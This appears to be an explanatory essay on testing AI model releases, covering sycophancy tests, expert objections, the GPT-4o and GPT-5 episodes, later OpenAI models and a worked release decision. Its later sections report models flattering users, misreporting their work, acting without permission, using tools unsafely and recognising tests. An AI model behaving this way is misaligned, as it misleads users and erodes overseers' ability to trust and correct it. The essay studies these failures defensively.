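Suppose that 5% of conversations are about personal decisions, such as whether to quit a job in anger. Users approve of the old version's responses in 60% of these conversations, because it often questions the user's plan. They approve of the new version's responses in 90%, because it nearly always agrees. If approval stays the same in all other conversations, overall approval rises by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points. All of this gain comes from the conversations where approval is the worst guide to quality.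 A larger A/B test would only measure the gain more precisely.

The A/B test was also a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Training had already rewarded the model for earning this kind of approval, so a good score was likely. Testers should keep at least one measure that was not used in training.

One such measure is the opinion of people who didn't write the prompt. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. With users' permission, the tester can show a sample of their conversations to outsiders. If the users prefer the candidate 60% of the time and the outsiders prefer it 45% of the time, the candidate may be flattering the users, or the outsiders may have misunderstood what the users needed. The tester should therefore read the conversations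 on which the two groups differ.

Once someone has identified flattery as the problem, it is easy to test for directly. The tester writes each prompt in two forms, presenting the same business plan as the user's own in one and as a stranger's in the other. If the new version praises 70% of the plans when they are the user's and 40% when they are a stranger's, it is flattering the user.

Lambert asks whether the withdrawn update might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate. That is possible, but better help with recipes would not make up for encouraging impulsive decisions, so personal conversations need their own minimum standard.

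### When experts object and users approve

If experts find the candidate's jokes weak but users enjoy them, the users' opinion should count, because the jokes are for them. Experts deserve more weight on qualities that users can't easily judge, such as legal accuracy or the effect of a model agreeing with a user for months. Experts' objections also matter more when the possible harm is serious or hard to reverse.

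Lambert explains why people tend to side with the measurements in such arguments. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. Researchers are used to improving what they can measure, and with so many measurements they can easily believe that nothing important is missing. He quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who thinks that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. This is too strong as a general rule. Companies publish accounts of warnings they wrongly ignored, but they seldom report that a mistaken tester delayed a good model.

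Heeding every warning has a cost that a company can estimate. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates have a serious hidden flaw. Experts feel uneasy about 7 of these, and also about 18 of the 90 sound candidates. Only 7 of the 25 warnings, or 28%, are right. A company that holds back every candidate that makes experts uneasy will prevent seven bad releases and needlessly delay 18 good ones. This is worthwhile if

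0.28 × cost of a bad release > 0.72 × cost of a needless delay

Delaying the release is therefore worthwhile only if a bad release would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a delay. Giving flattering advice to hundreds of millions of people probably does far more harm than waiting two weeks, but giving them slightly duller poems may not.

The delay can be short if the company responds to the warning with another test. The tester asks the expert which conversations caused the unease, writes perhaps 100 similar prompts, and has raters who haven't heard about the objection compare the two versions. OpenAI's testers had noticed the tone, and a few days of this testing might have shown how often it led the model to agree with users. If the new test finds nothing, the company can release the candidate and keep the objection on record. After several releases, it can replace my invented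 7 and 18 with its own figures.

The company also has to decide who can overrule whom. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards for the most severe risks. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A smaller company could require whoever overrules an expert to write down why.

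### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. GPT-5 was stronger on tests of programming, mathematics and health. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to invite flattery, flattering responses fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But many regular users were upset because they found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a companion or a creative partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer.

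GPT-5 could be better at solving problems and still worse for someone who mainly wanted a familiar voice. A win rate doesn't measure how much such people lose. If 70 of 100 users slightly prefer the new model and 30 prefer the old one, the new model wins 70% of the votes, even if five of the 30 have built a daily routine around the old model. Blind comparisons of single responses also leave out familiarity, because raters don't know which model they are reading. Before removing an old version, a company should ask its regular users how much they would mind losing it and report their answers separately.

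The protest did not prove that most users preferred GPT-4o, since people who complain are self-selected. It also did not show how many users missed the model's warmth and how many missed its tendency to agree with them. A company might want to restore only the warmth.

When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Among 800 million users, that is 800,000 people. The percentage probably understates the demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

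### Letting users choose

Keeping the old version available lets people switch when they are ready, but the company then has to run both versions and fix safety problems in both. Some people may also keep choosing the version that flatters them. Offering both versions therefore suits differences in taste, but the company should not offer a version that fails a safety requirement.

A company can also offer personality settings. After the April rollback, OpenAI argued that one default could not suit 500 million people and promised a choice of several. Settings can satisfy both the tenant who wants a firm letter and the one who wants a friendly letter, but each setting changes the model's responses and so needs testing like a new version. A warm setting needs particular care, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models made more factual errors. Many people will never open the settings,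 so the company still has to choose a good default.

Personalisation, which adapts responses to what the system has stored about each user, is even harder to test. OpenAI found that stored memories made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so generally. Lambert points out that testers would need to invent users who represent normal use, and could never cover it completely. Even a modest test with four personalities, three amounts of stored memory and five kinds of user would have 60 combinations, and 100 prompts for each would require 6,000 comparisons.

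A tester can compare the versions on a random sample of these combinations and reserve fuller testing for requirements that apply to everyone. For example, the assistant may adapt its tone to each tenant, but it has to give every tenant the correct legal deadline.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's later standards

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *The Wall Street Journal*). But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest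 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6 Astra had set a fairly high standard for its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The decision also fits the rules that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o rollback. Before then, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. However, the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra had shown up in formal tests, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would now delay a model because of experts' unease alone.

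OpenAI does not seem to reject every candidate that is worse in some respect. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the company's findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. His concern is reasonable, since a model that behaves better during tests can meet a pass criterion and still behave badly in use.

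Outside testers' findings can still lead a developer to change a model shortly before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when tested without the finished product's separate filters. After SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of these requests. The variants with full safeguards had refused them throughout. A late fix can affect other qualities of the model, so the tester should repeat the main comparisons on the final version.

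OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, the company confines models to isolated computer environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it guards against misuse and bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that monitoring, fixed tests, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour each have weaknesses, which is a good reason to use all of them.

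### A worked decision

Suppose the company behind the tenants' assistant has a warmer candidate version. Before testing, the company writes down four criteria, all of which the candidate must meet.

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall: the whole interval for the win rate is above 50% | 57% (53.9% to 60.1%) | Yes |
| At most five points worse for tenants who learned English as adults: the whole interval is above 45% | 44% (39.1% to 48.9%) | No |
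| No severe failure in 600 responses to high-risk prompts | One failure | No |
| If an expert objects, a targeted test finds no significant decline | Correct in 78 of 100 cases, against 91 for the old version | No |

The intervals assume 1,000 independent ratings overall and 400 from tenants who learned English as adults. These tenants make up 15% of users, and many found the candidate's chatty letters hard to follow. In the severe failure, the candidate told a tenant she could ignore a court date.

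A housing adviser objected that the new version took the tenant's side too readily. The company wrote 100 prompts in which the tenant was in the wrong, and lawyers checked whether each response pointed this out, without knowing which version had written it. The new version did so in 13 fewer responses than the old one. The margin of error was about ten points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

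Without written criteria, someone could dismiss each of these results by arguing, for example, that tenants who learned English as adults are a minority, or that one failure in 600 may be bad luck. If both versions had the same failure rate, a single failure would be equally likely to come from either. But the company had set an absolute limit on these failures because of the possible harm. With 500 high-risk messages a week, a rate of one in 600 would mean almost one failure a week.

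The company therefore keeps the old version for everyone. If the second criterion had been the only problem, the company could have offered the new version only to fluent English speakers, but fluent speakers also need to know when to go to court.

The developers shorten the candidate's sentences and train it to correct tenants who are wrong. They then repeat every test with new prompts. The candidate's win rate is now 54% (50.9% to 57.1%) overall and 51% (46.1% to 55.9%) among tenants who learned English as adults. None of its 600 responses contains a severe failure, and it corrects the tenant in 89 of 100 cases, compared with 90 for the old version. The candidate meets all four criteria, though its overall lead is three points smaller than before the changes.

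Even with no failures in 600 responses, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, or two or three failures a week across all users. The company therefore begins with an A/B test on 5% of users. They send about 25 high-risk messages a week, and a lawyer reads every response to those messages. If she finds a severe failure, the company moves everyone back to the old version that day. If she finds none in four weeks, the company gives the new version to 25% of users and adds more lawyers to read the responses.
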